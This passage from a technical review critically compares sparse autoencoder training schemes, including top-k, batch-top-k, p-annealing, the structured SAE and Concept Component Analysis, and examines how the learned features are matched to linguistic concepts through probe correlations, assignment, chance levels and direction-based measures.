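If the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the pre-activations are correct, the reconstruction error is the sum of the squares of the discarded pre-activations. This is 16 + 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 26.25 for top-k and 9 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 14.25 for batch-top-k. Batch-top-k reduces the total error by almost half, but it raises the error on the second token from 1.25 to 5.25. That token's reconstruction is now just the decoder's offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, as it is for every token without active features.

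*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimization. In top-k, each token has its own constraint and therefore its own penalty strength, while in batch-top-k all tokens in the batch share one constraint and one penalty strength. In the example, top-k in effect uses a threshold between 4 and 5 for the first token and between 1 and 2 for the second, while batch-top-k uses a single threshold between 3 and 4 for both.

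During training, then, whether a feature is active on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. This would be awkward in a concept test, because the features of "accepts" would change with the rest of the word list. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\right],$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ on token $i$ after the selection. For each of a number of batches, they take the smallest value that survived, and then they average these minimums. A feature is active on a new token if its value exceeds $\theta$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same two-stage procedure in its review of SAE types, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE it trains, so the method is still current. The threshold comes from running text, however. If isolated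 words produce generally smaller or larger pre-activations, the average number of active features on them can be far from $k$.

Bussmann and colleagues tested batch-top-k on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using a billion training tokens, five times as many as Liu and colleagues used. With an average of 32 active features per token, batch-top-k reconstructed both models' activations better than top-k did, and replacing the original activations with its reconstructions harmed the models' predictions less. The number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Most of the tokens with very few active features were the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information.

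They didn't measure the interpretability of batch-top-k features, but expected it to be about the same as for top-k because the methods are so similar. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data cast some doubt on this, since top-k recovered far more of the true directions than batch-top-k did. Batch-top-k's better reconstruction is therefore only weak evidence that it will have higher match scores.

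### P-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues kept the ReLU encoder and the penalty, but changed the penalty's shape during training. At training step $s$ it is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i z_i^{\,p_s},$$

with an exponent $p_s$ that starts at 1 and ends at 0.2. At $p = 1$ this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every active feature adds about 1 to the sum whatever its value, so the sum approaches the number of active features.

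At $p = 1$, the feature values (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both have a penalty of 1, so the penalty does not favour using one feature instead of two. At $p = 0.5$ the penalties are 1.41 and 1, and at $p = 0.2$ they are 1.74 and 1. A lower exponent therefore favours solutions with fewer active features over those that spread the same total across more features.

Lowering $p$ below 1 also reduces the shrinkage of strong features. Shrinkage depends on the slope of the penalty, $\lambda p z^{p-1}$, where $z$ is the feature's value. At $p = 1$ the slope is the same for all values. At $p = 0.2$, leaving $\lambda$ aside, it is about 0.06 at $z = 5$ and 1.26 at $z = 0.1$, so strong features hardly shrink while the penalty still pushes weak ones towards zero.

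The exponent starts at 1 rather than 0.2 because, in initial experiments with low exponents, Karvonen and colleagues found that training got stuck in poor solutions. The single-feature example shows how this can happen. For any $p$ below 1, the slope of the penalty becomes infinitely steep as $z$ approaches zero, so a feature with a value close enough to zero is pushed to zero even if it would greatly improve the reconstruction. At $p = 1$, the slope is just $\lambda$, which a useful feature can overcome. They therefore keep $p$ at 1 until the SAE has found a roughly good solution, then lower it linearly until the end of training.

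Changing the exponent also changes the overall size of the penalty, so $\lambda$ has to change with it:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\,\frac{\sum z_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum z_i^{\,p_{s+1}}},$$

where both sums run over all features and the most recent batches. If the only values were (0.5, 0.5) and $p$ went from 1 to 0.5 in one step, which is a much bigger step than any in real training, $\lambda$ would fall to 71% of its previous value and the penalty would stay at 1. With a constant $\lambda$, Karvonen and colleagues found the penalty far too weak early in training, and the result was worse than with a constant exponent. This is what one would expect if most feature values are below 1, since the penalty on such values grows as $p$ falls.

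They tested p-annealing in a way that resembles the test on the 27 concepts. They trained SAEs on models that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello, where the board position supplies known concepts, such as a knight on f3. One of their measures finds the single feature that best classifies each such property of the board, then averages the scores of these features. On this and more conventional measures, p-annealing improved on the L1 penalty and did about as well as gated SAEs, which need more computation. Unlike batch-top-k, p-annealing was therefore introduced with evidence about known concepts, although chess positions are very different from linguistic concepts such as verb endings.

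P-annealing doesn't directly set the number of active features. Liu and colleagues start with $\lambda = 0.1$ and phase the penalty in over 400 steps, but neither setting ensures that the p-annealed SAEs match their top-k SAEs, which have 32 active features per token. On Pythia-70m, the p-annealed SAE had about a third of top-k's reconstruction error, which would be surprising if it used equally few features. The comparison may therefore partly reflect the p-annealed SAE having more active features. Training top-k at several values of $k$ would show how much this matters.

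The ReLU encoder may give p-annealing another advantage on this test. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the encoder's rule determines what kind of concept a feature can match. A ReLU feature is active only on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A top-k feature is active only when its value is among the $k$ largest, which gives its active region a more complicated shape, roughly a set of cones. This suits some concepts that no flat boundary can isolate. But a fixed $k$ assumes that all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions, whereas days of the week need a plane and a contrast such as true and false may need only a line.

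The test on the 27 concepts uses a linear probe, which has a flat boundary, as the reference for every concept. The test therefore uses the kind of concept that Hindupur and colleagues associate with ReLU encoders. A higher score for p-annealing than for top-k is good evidence about concepts of this kind, but the two might rank differently on circular or multi-dimensional concepts.

### The structured SAE

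Liu and colleagues took the match scores of the existing schemes as a sign that sparsity alone may not be enough to separate concepts. The model of text behind their theorem allows concepts to depend on one another. For example, a recipe is more likely than a novel to contain imperatives, and a French text is more likely than a German one to mention Lyon. A sparsity penalty adds up the features one by one and ignores such connections. The structured SAE adds a second encoder that is supposed to capture them:

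$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_S(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_S), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_R(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_R), \qquad z = S + R .$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the sum $z$. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s\left(\|S\|_{p_s}^{p_s} + \gamma \|R\|_{\text{nuc}}\right).$$

The penalty on $S$ is the one from p-annealing. The penalty on $R$ is the nuclear norm, with a weight $\gamma$.

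The nuclear norm is applied to a matrix of the $R$ values for a batch, with one row per token and one column per feature. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If the rank is 1, every row is a multiple of the same pattern, and all the features rise and fall together. Like the number of active features, the rank is a whole number that is hard to minimize directly, so the nuclear norm is the standard substitute. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly each pattern contributes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum, just as the L1 norm replaces a count of active features with a sum of their values.

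Take two tokens and two features again. In one solution both features are active on both tokens, and in the other each token has its own feature:

| Feature values on the two tokens | Sum of values | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) | 2.83 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2.83 |

The squares of the values add up to 4 in both solutions, but the L1 penalty is lower when the features are separate, and the nuclear norm is lower when they move together. The two penalties presumably apply to different encoders because they favor different solutions.

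This may not improve the match between single features and single concepts. The nuclear norm makes the features in $R$ more alike, while the test requires a feature that responds to one concept and not to its neighbours. $R$ could still help by absorbing what many concepts share and leaving cleaner features in $S$, but the score uses the sum of the two. $R$ also has no sparsity penalty, so $z$ can have many more active features than $S$. Dependence between concepts also doesn't imply low rank. Liu and colleagues present low rank as one option among several and call the method an early exploration.

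Computing all the singular values of a 10,000 × 32,768 matrix at every step would take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues approximate the nuclear norm by adding up only the largest ones, for example the top 64. This sum equals the nuclear norm if the rank is at most 64. If the rank is higher, the penalty shrinks the largest singular values and leaves the small ones alone, even though lowering the rank requires removing the small ones. Determining how close $R$ comes to low rank in practice would require a separate measurement.

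They varied the weight $\gamma$ while keeping all other settings fixed:

| Weight $\gamma$ | Mean match score | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.691 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.695 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.704 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.021 |

The weight seems to matter little over a thousandfold range. The best and worst means differ by 0.019, about one standard deviation, which is weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a moderate weight is beneficial. The mean of 0.704 nearly equals the average of the structured SAE's 27 scores on Pythia-70m, so the ablation probably used that model. If so, even the smallest weight gave a higher mean than ordinary p-annealing, which scored about 0.65 there. This suggests that much of the gain comes from having a second encoder without a sparsity penalty, rather than from the low-rank structure that motivated it. An SAE with two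 encoders and some other mild penalty on $R$ would be a useful control.

### Concept Component Analysis

ConCA is based on the theorem that a last-layer activation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts. Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that if this is right, two standard parts of an SAE are in the wrong place.

If the activation is a linear mixture of log-probabilities, a method that tries to recover them should reverse the mixture with another linear map, so a ReLU has no obvious role. It would even do harm, because log-probabilities are never positive. An encoder that found them exactly and then applied a ReLU would set them all to zero.

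The other is the sparsity penalty. In an ordinary SAE, zero means that a feature is inactive. For a log-probability, zero means that the concept is certainly present, since $\log 1 = 0$. Suppose three concepts have the probabilities 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. Their logarithms are about −0.01, −4.6 and −4.6. An L1 penalty on these numbers would be 9.2, nearly all of it from the two absent concepts, and training would push them towards being present. After applying the exponential function, the numbers are 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 again, and the penalty of 1.01 comes almost entirely from the concept that is present. A sparsity penalty therefore makes sense only after an exponential. This gives

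$$\hat{z} = N(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat{z} + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|g(\hat{z})\|_1 ,$$

where $g$ is a function that resembles the exponential and $N$ is a step meant to prevent overfitting, usually some form of normalization.

The argument against penalizing raw log-probabilities is convincing, but it doesn't show that the exponentiated values should be sparse. The theorem has a separate entry for each value of each concept, such as "past" and "not past", whose probabilities always add up to 1. If ConCA recovered both values of every concept, the probabilities would add up to the number of concepts for every text, and the L1 penalty would be constant. The penalty can help only if ConCA learns just one value of each concept, the one that is usually absent. Liu and colleagues take sparsity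 from the superposition hypothesis rather than from the theorem, and say that other constraints could replace it.

The normalization step also departs from the theory. Layer normalization shifts and rescales the 32,768 encoder outputs for each token to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Some outputs must then be positive, but log-probabilities can't be. The shift and scale also vary from token to token, so they make the encoder nonlinear and can change correlations, which a fixed shift and scale would not. Without a ReLU, practically every feature is non-zero on every token, so the output isn't sparse in the usual sense.

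The exact exponential grows so fast that it causes numerical problems for large inputs. Liu and colleagues tried SoftPlus, ELU and SELU as substitutes. SoftPlus is $\log(1 + e^z)$. At $z = -4$ it is 0.018, almost the same as $e^{-4}$, but at $z = 10$ it is about 10, while $e^{10}$ is over 22,000. ELU and SELU also curve exponentially below zero and grow linearly above it, but they level off at a negative number instead of at zero. Unless one adds a constant, the absolute value of ELU or SELU is smallest at $z = 0$, so an L1 penalty would again push absent concepts towards $z = 0$.

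For the ablation, they combined these three functions with seven versions of the step $N$:

- layer normalization
- group normalization, which does the same within 4, 8, 16 or 32 groups of features
- batch normalization, which rescales each feature across the tokens in a batch
- dropout, which sets random outputs to zero during training.

Each of the 21 combinations was trained three times on Pythia-70m at each of several penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.00005. All versions except those with batch normalization had a mean match score of about 0.72 to 0.74. Layer normalization gave the lowest reconstruction error, and with group normalization the error rose slightly as the number of groups increased. The activation function made little difference. SoftPlus was slightly better with layer normalization and dropout, SELU was slightly better with batch normalization, and all three functions were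 about equal with group normalization.

The penalty weight also had little effect on the match score, even when it varied by a factor of 2,000. If sparsity after an exponential were the main reason for ConCA's performance, the penalty weight should matter, and ELU and SELU should do noticeably worse than SoftPlus. How the encoder output is normalized seems to matter more. All 21 combinations include some form of the step $N$ and omit the ReLU, so the ablation can't separate the effect of dropping the ReLU from the effect of normalizing.

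Liu and colleagues also tested the exact exponential, which is ideal according to the theory. To keep it stable, they clipped the activations of Pythia-70m to a limited range. Across four ranges, from ±20 to ±50, the exact exponential had mean match scores between 0.701 and 0.706 and reconstruction errors between 10.6 and 11.2. SoftPlus, without clipping, scored 0.732 with an error of 7.6. They interpret this as support for SoftPlus, which is reasonable as practical advice. But the result fits poorly with the theoretical explanation, because the function that follows the theory exactly did worse than an approximation that departs from it for large values. The clipping may account for some of the difference.

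Better support for the theory comes from a simulation like the one that tested the original theorem, with five two-valued concepts that depended on one another. Liu and colleagues applied both methods to the trained network's ten-dimensional representations. ConCA with layer normalization had a mean correlation of 0.81 with the probes, compared with 0.64 for a p-annealed SAE. The simulation follows the theorem's model of text, which is where ConCA should do best, and the two methods again differ in normalization as well.

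Liu and colleagues also tuned ConCA on the same 27 concepts they used to compare it with SAEs, but ran the SAE schemes with fixed settings, which gives ConCA some advantage. Choosing among ConCA's versions probably helped it only a little, since most of them scored nearly the same, but the SAEs might have gained more from a similar search, especially over $k$.

### Common schemes missing from both comparisons

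Three other widely used types of SAE appear in neither paper:

- **Gated SAEs** use one set of encoder weights to decide which features are active and another to decide how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the decision, so the strengths don't shrink.
- **JumpReLU SAEs** learn a separate threshold for each feature, set values below it to zero, and leave values above it unchanged. Training penalizes the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient. Batch-top-k with its fixed threshold works in nearly the same way after training, except that all features share one threshold.
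- **Matryoshka SAEs** train nested sets of features, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. This encourages the smallest set to learn general concepts and makes it harder for narrow features to absorb them.

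## How a learned feature is matched to a concept

An SAE learns thousands of unlabelled features under any training scheme, so researchers need a way to decide which of them, if any, represents a given concept, such as the past tense. Liu and colleagues compare each feature's activation with the output of a probe for the concept; the two should rise and fall together across a list of test words. Researchers who work with artificial data usually check whether a feature's decoder direction points the same way as the true one. Each method detects failures that the other misses, and the activation-based score can be high by chance on short word lists.

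### The procedure

The match score takes six steps:

1. For each of the 27 concepts, train a logistic probe on the activations of its words and record the probe's output for each word. The output is the log-odds: 0 means undecided, and positive numbers favour the concept's second value.
2. Run the same activations through the SAE and record all 32,768 feature values for each word.
3. Replace every feature value $z$ by $e^z$.
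4. For every concept and every feature, compute the Pearson correlation between the probe's output and the exponentiated feature values.
5. Give each concept a feature of its own, so that the sum of the 27 correlations is as large as possible.
6. Average the 27 correlations.

In symbols, let $W_c$ be the words for concept $c$, $u_c(w)$ the probe's output for word $w$, and $z_j(w)$ the value of feature $j$. Then

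$$R_{c,j} = \operatorname{corr}_{w \in W_c}\left(u_c(w),\, e^{z_j(w)}\right), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{27}\max_{\pi}\sum_{c} R_{c,\pi(c)},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of giving the concepts different features. A correlation of 1 means that a rising straight line relates the two quantities perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.

Liu and colleagues derive the score from their theorem. They conclude that if the activation is a linear function of the concepts' log-probabilities, and the SAE rebuilds the same activation as a linear function of its features, then the features must be linearly related to the log-probabilities. This doesn't quite follow, because many different sets of feature values can rebuild the same activation (in Pythia-70m, 32,768 features feed into 512 activation entries), and most of them have no simple relation to the log-probabilities. The score still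 makes sense without the theorem.

### Giving each concept its own feature

Step 5 is an assignment problem, like giving each of several workers a different job. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying all of them, which would be impossible here, since there are about $10^{122}$. Here is a small example with three concepts, three features and invented correlations:

| Concept | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
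|---|---|---|---|
| verb to third person singular | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| noun to plural | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| male to female | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Feature A might respond to any word that ends in "s", so it is the best match for both the verb and plural concepts. If A is assigned to the verb concept because 0.90 is the highest score, the best remaining matches are B for plurals and C for gender, and the mean score is 0.60.

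The algorithm turns each correlation into a cost by subtracting it from 1, then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from the whole row, and the smallest remaining cost in each column from the whole column. Every assignment uses each row and each column exactly once, so these subtractions lower the cost of all assignments equally and leave their order unchanged. The result is:

| Concept | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
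|---|---|---|---|
| verb to third person singular | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| noun to plural | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| male to female | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |

No entry in the table is negative, so an assignment that uses only zeros must be the best one. Here, that assignment matches feature B to the verb concept, A to plurals and C to gender. The mean correlation is (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.75. Larger tables usually need further rounds of subtraction before such an assignment appears.

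The verb concept scores 0.80 although the SAE has a feature that matches it at 0.90, so a concept's score depends partly on which other concepts are in the test. This affects the 27 concepts because six of them are contrasts among four verb forms. Suppose an ideal SAE had exactly one feature per verb form. Its "-ed" feature would perfectly match the three contrasts that go from the plain, "-ing" and "-s" forms to the "-ed" form, but it could be assigned to only one of them. The "-s" feature would match two contrasts and the "-ing" feature one. This SAE could therefore get a perfect score on only three of the six contrasts, while an SAE with several near-copies of the "-ed" feature could do better. Liu and colleagues describe 1.0 as perfect recovery, but an SAE without redundant features probably couldn't average 1.0.

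### What the papers leave unclear

The six steps are a reconstruction. The appendix of the 2025 paper describes a different procedure, which cannot have produced the results. It stacks the 27 probe outputs into one vector, arranges the exponentiated features in a table with 27 rows, and correlates the vector with each column. This gives one number per feature, but the Hungarian algorithm requires one for each pair of concept and feature, and the paper reports a separate score for each concept. There is also no reason to expect a feature that tracks a single concept to correlate with this vector, since one entry measures how clearly a word is an "-s" form and another how clearly it is French.

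The obvious fix is to correlate over the words of one concept at a time, as in step 4. Another is to apply every probe to all 4,048 words in the test, which would be stricter because a feature for "-s" verbs would then score lower for being active on "albums" or "Paris". The first reading fits the scores better. Pronoun to possessive, with only four pairs, has the highest score in most of the SAEs. That would be expected from chance if each concept has its own short list of words, and would be a strange coincidence otherwise.

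*Concept Component Analysis* doesn't fully resolve this. In the main text, Liu and colleagues correlate the feature itself with the probe's estimate of the concept's log-probability. Their algorithm listing exponentiates the features first and repeats the vector of 27 entries, but the explanation below it refers to the logit of the corresponding concept, which again suggests a comparison with one concept at a time. Neither paper specifies whether a strong negative correlation counts as a match. This matters for SAEs because a ReLU feature can be active for only one side of a contrast. If an SAE has a feature for male words but none for female ones, "male to female" gets a correlation near −1, which is an excellent match if the sign is ignored and no match otherwise. The code would answer these questions, and the 2025 paper says it will be released on publication.

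The exponential in step 3 is also questionable because a logistic probe outputs log-odds, not a probability. In theory, a feature estimates a log-probability, so its exponential estimates a probability, and the 2025 paper describes the comparison as one between two probabilities. Suppose the probe gives four words the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a feature has the same values. Their correlation is 1, but it falls to 0.84 when the exponential is applied to the feature.

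Exponentiation can lower the score much more when feature values are large. For example, a probe might output −3 for the plain forms of four verbs and +3 for their "-s" forms. A feature that is 0 on the plain forms and 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the "-s" forms separates the two groups perfectly, and its correlation with the probe is 0.85. After exponentiation, the values 2 and 8 become about 7 and 2,981, and the correlation falls to 0.44. If we divide all the feature's values by 10 and make its decoder direction 10 times as long, the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly as before, but the score rises to 0.79.

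If the published scores use the exponential as described, they depend partly on the scale of the feature values. Fixing the length of the decoder directions removes the arbitrary choice of scale within one SAE, but the scale still depends on the size of the model's activations, which may differ between models. This dependence on scale could also favour versions of ConCA with layer normalization, which keeps typical feature values near 1. The exponential overflows in 32-bit arithmetic for values above about 88, so the code must handle large values separately. A rank correlation would give the same result with or without the exponential, because it uses only how the words rank.

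ReLU features have a further disadvantage compared with ConCA's. A ReLU feature is zero on every input that doesn't activate it, but the probe's output still varies across those inputs. If the probe outputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 on four inputs, a feature equal to the positive part of those outputs is 0, 0, 1 and 3, and its correlation with the probe is 0.91 before exponentiation. A ConCA feature has no ReLU, so its correlation could reach 1. The probe is therefore not an entirely neutral reference for comparing the two methods.

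### How high the score can be by chance

Suppose that an SAE's features had nothing to do with the test words and their values were random noise. With 32,768 features to choose from, some would still correlate with the probe's output. To see how strongly, assume that the noise is normally distributed and independent across words and features. For one feature and $n$ words, the quantity

$$t = r\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

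then follows Student's t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The useful threshold is the correlation $r$ that a noise feature exceeds with a probability of 1 in 32,768, because on average one feature in the SAE will exceed it. With 8 words, for example, a noise feature has a correlation above 0.97 about once in 30,000 cases.

A top-k SAE has fewer candidate features. With 32 active features per word, at most 256 features can be active across a list of 8 words, and a feature that is never active has no correlation with anything. The last column repeats the calculation with this smaller number of candidates.

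| Words | Example of a concept | Chance level, 32,768 candidates | Chance level, 32 candidates per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | pronoun to possessive | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 50 | small to big | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 100 | verb to third person singular | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 456 | German to Spanish | 0.19 | 0.18 |

If negative correlations also count, the number of candidates effectively doubles, but this raises the level for 50 words only from 0.54 to 0.55.

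For pronoun to possessive, Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.97 to 0.98 for p-annealed SAEs and 0.90 to 0.94 for top-k SAEs. Noise would score almost as high, so these scores provide very little evidence about whether the SAEs have a feature for possessive pronouns. The average still gives this concept the same weight as German to Spanish, where a score of 0.6 or more is far above chance.

The assumptions behind the table are crude, and the errors can go either way:

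- Features aren't independent of each other. Many respond to similar things, which reduces the effective number of candidates and lowers the chance level.
- Sparse features aren't normally distributed. If a feature has the same value on $m$ words, all on the same side of the concept, and is inactive on the other words, its correlation with a two-valued probe output is only $\sqrt{m/(n-m)}$. On a list of 50 words, a feature that is active on three of them can't exceed 0.25 or so.
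- The words aren't independent either. If the activations of the test words differ mainly along a few directions, and the concept is one of them, even random features will often line up with it, which raises the chance level. If the main differences are between one verb and another, random features will mostly follow those and the chance level falls.

Real scores show that the table sometimes overstates chance. For small to big, top-k SAEs scored between 0.29 and 0.40, below the lower of the two chance levels for 50 words. Normally distributed noise features would have scored higher than the trained SAEs. The chance level for sparse features on this list must therefore be lower than 0.44, though the calculation doesn't show by how much.

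The number of candidates also affects comparisons between training schemes. A scheme that leaves more features active has more chances to match a probe by accident. ConCA leaves more active, and p-annealing may too. Both had higher average scores than top-k, and chance matches could explain some of the difference, especially on the shorter lists. They would hardly matter for the translation concepts, where both chance levels are below 0.3.

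A direct measurement would be better than any such formula. One could swap the two words in randomly chosen pairs, train a new probe on the scrambled labels, and repeat the matching with the same SAE. This removes only the concept and keeps the real features, including their correlations and how often they are inactive. Repeating the test several hundred times for each concept and SAE would take little compute, since it needs no new SAE training. Pronoun to possessive has only four word pairs, which can be swapped in only 16 ways, so the test could never give strong evidence for that concept.

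Liu and colleagues used permuted labels as a baseline for their identity-matrix test, but the published procedure for the match score has no such step. The 2026 paper adds 23 concepts, such as positive to negative sentiment, with 50 pairs each. This is an improvement because the chance level is roughly the same for all the new concepts, so they can at least be compared with each other.

### Using the same words twice

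The procedure uses each word list to train the probe, choose the feature, and score the match. Because a probe can fit almost any labels on such short lists, its output on its training words nearly copies the labels, including any accidental differences between the sides. Choosing the feature on the same words adds the chance effect from the table, since the top candidate among thousands usually scores highest partly by luck.

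Splitting the words would solve both problems. One would train the probe and choose the feature on half the pairs, then compute the correlation on the other half. For pure noise, the correlation on the new words would be around zero, however high it was on the old ones. Liu and colleagues used this kind of split for the identity-matrix test but not for the match score.

In the 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues trained some probes on 70% of the words to check whether activations determine the concepts. They measured the uncertainty of the probes' predictions in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. It was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits in Pythia-70m and mostly below 0.15 bits in the two larger models. This suggests that the probes are usable references, but the evidence is incomplete because a probe can be confident and wrong. Accuracy on the remaining 30% of the words would be more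 informative. The check also doesn't test the choice of features.

The 2025 paper instead argues that the score is reliable because it ranks the SAEs in much the same way as reconstruction error does. This is weak support. A match score is meant to capture something that reconstruction error misses, so agreement between the two could also mean that the score adds little.

### Comparing directions instead

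For artificial data, the simplest measure takes one true direction, finds the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, and counts the direction as recovered if the cosine exceeds some bar, often 0.9. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) summarizes the whole SAE in one number:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, N)}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\cos(a_i, d_j)\right| .$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, $N$ is the number of true directions, and the sum runs over the one-to-one pairing of true directions $a_i$ and decoder directions $d_j$ that maximizes it. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing too. Despite its name, the MCC is an average of cosines and doesn't use feature activations.

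*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses MCC to compare SAEs on artificial activations meant to resemble real ones. Each activation has 768 entries and is a sum of about 34 out of 16,384 known directions. Some directions are common, but most are rare. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies, in which one direction can be present only if another is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the number of true directions, because SAEs trained on language models are probably too small as well. It can still have a perfect MCC if it recovers any 4,096 of the directions exactly.

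A high cosine is much less likely to arise by chance than a high match score, because the cosine is computed over 768 entries, while a correlation over the pronoun list uses only 8 words. The best of 16,384 random directions would have an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with a given target. For a concept direction in Pythia-70m, the best of 32,768 random decoder directions would reach about 0.18. Real decoder directions aren't spread evenly over the space, so the best cosine expected by chance is probably higher, but a cosine of 0.9 is still very unlikely to be an accident.

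In addition to using the MCC, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each feature as a detector for the true direction that best matches its decoder direction. Precision is how often the true direction is present when the feature is active, recall is how often the feature is active when the true direction is present, and the F1 score combines the two. They also measure uniqueness to check whether many features have the same best match. In their comparison of five training schemes, Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select active features one after another, reconstructed well by exploiting slight overlaps between the true directions, without learning the directions themselves.

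The MCC can't simply replace the match score on a language model, because the model's true directions are unknown. Using the mean differences between word pairs as targets instead would bring back the problem of arbitrary coordinates.

### Matching directions with silent features

The encoder determines when a feature is active, so a feature can have exactly the right decoder direction and still be inactive whenever the concept is present.

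*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Mohamed Bal, July 2026) measures how often this happens in a small network. The network had to represent 32 properties of its input in 8 dimensions. It represented 22 well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained two top-k SAEs with 128 features each on the network's activations, a good one with $k = 4$ and a deliberately degraded one with $k = 13$. For each of the 22 properties, he took the feature with the highest absolute cosine, presented 500 inputs in which only that property was present, and checked whether the feature ever activated.

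The abstract states that among features with a cosine of at least 0.90, up to 77% in the degraded SAE and 9% in the well-trained one never became active. The 77% doesn't fit the rest of the paper, where it refers to 17 of the degraded SAE's 22 best matches, regardless of cosine. The paper identifies only one of these 17 as reaching 0.90, with a cosine of 0.92. Most of the others can't have reached it, because this SAE recovered only about 11% of the 22 properties, or two or three, at that threshold.

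Bal repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic training procedure, and those figures do refer to features above the bar:

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Properties with a match of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matches that were never active | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

The difference between the good and the degraded SAE is far smaller in the repeat than in the abstract. The percentages are also unreliable, because the same degraded configuration recovered about 11% of the properties in the original runs and 82% in the repeat. Bal attributes this to the training having reached different weights. The safest conclusion is that silent matches exist even in a good SAE and that a high cosine doesn't rule them out, since the two in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999.

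The network stored some properties as pairs of opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues also found, and the SAE learned a single feature for each pair. The feature's decoder direction is parallel to both properties' directions except for sign, which the absolute cosine ignores. But the encoder only passes positive values, so the feature is active for one property and never for its opposite. In one case, the feature was active on every input with one property and on none with the other, yet it counted as recovering both under the absolute cosine.

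A silent feature can still control a property that it can't detect. When Bal forced such features to take a suitable value, they changed the network's output for the intended property and almost nothing else. The match score measures only detection, so their score would be zero if it counts only positive correlations.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. Only seven had a sufficiently close decoder direction, and one of these seven features was never active. Seven matches are too few for the one-in-seven rate to be very informative. A handful of features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Without a one-to-one assignment, an SAE could get credit for the same feature repeatedly. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this in the match score, although it also penalizes the overlapping verb contrasts.

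### When several features share a concept

All of these measures look for one feature per concept, and they all give low scores when the SAE divides the concept among several. Suppose that one feature is active on half of the "-s" forms and another on the other half, always with the same value. Together they identify the "-s" forms perfectly, since their sum is high on every "-s" form and zero on every plain form. The match score only sees one of them. If $s$ features divide the concept evenly in this way and the probe's output has two values, the formula for sparse features gives a correlation of

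$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2s-1}} .$$

If an SAE splits a concept cleanly between two features, the best feature scores 0.58. The score falls to 0.45 for three features and 0.23 for ten. But a score of 0.58 can also come from an SAE whose best feature follows the concept only loosely. The difference matters to someone who wants to detect the concept, because adding up two features is easy.

Absorption lowers the correlation less when it affects only a few words. If a general "-s" feature is active on 40 of the 50 "-s" forms and more specific features replace it on the other ten, the correlation is still 0.82.

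The measures react differently to other failures. For the split concept in this table, each of the two decoder directions is the concept direction plus an equally long perpendicular part:

| Failure | Match score | Cosine or MCC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decoder direction, but never active for the concept | low | high | 0 |
| Active on all the right test words, but also on unrelated text | high | can be high | low |
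| Two features share the concept evenly | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Very short word list | high by chance | no effect | no effect |

The match score has a serious gap because it doesn't measure whether a feature also responds to unrelated text. The test for "-s" verbs contains only plain forms and "-s" forms, so a feature that responds to every word ending in "s" gets a perfect score. The F1 score would be lower for such a feature, but computing it requires labeling every piece of text by whether the concept is present. This is easy with artificial data but takes a lot of work with real text. For some concepts, such as capitalization, a simple program could label ordinary text well enough.

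To deal with splitting, one could look for the two or three features whose weighted sum best matches the probe. A large improvement over the best single feature would suggest that the SAE has split the concept. But 32,768 features form about 537 million pairs, so the chance level would rise considerably. It would then be essential to choose the features on one set of words and score them on another.

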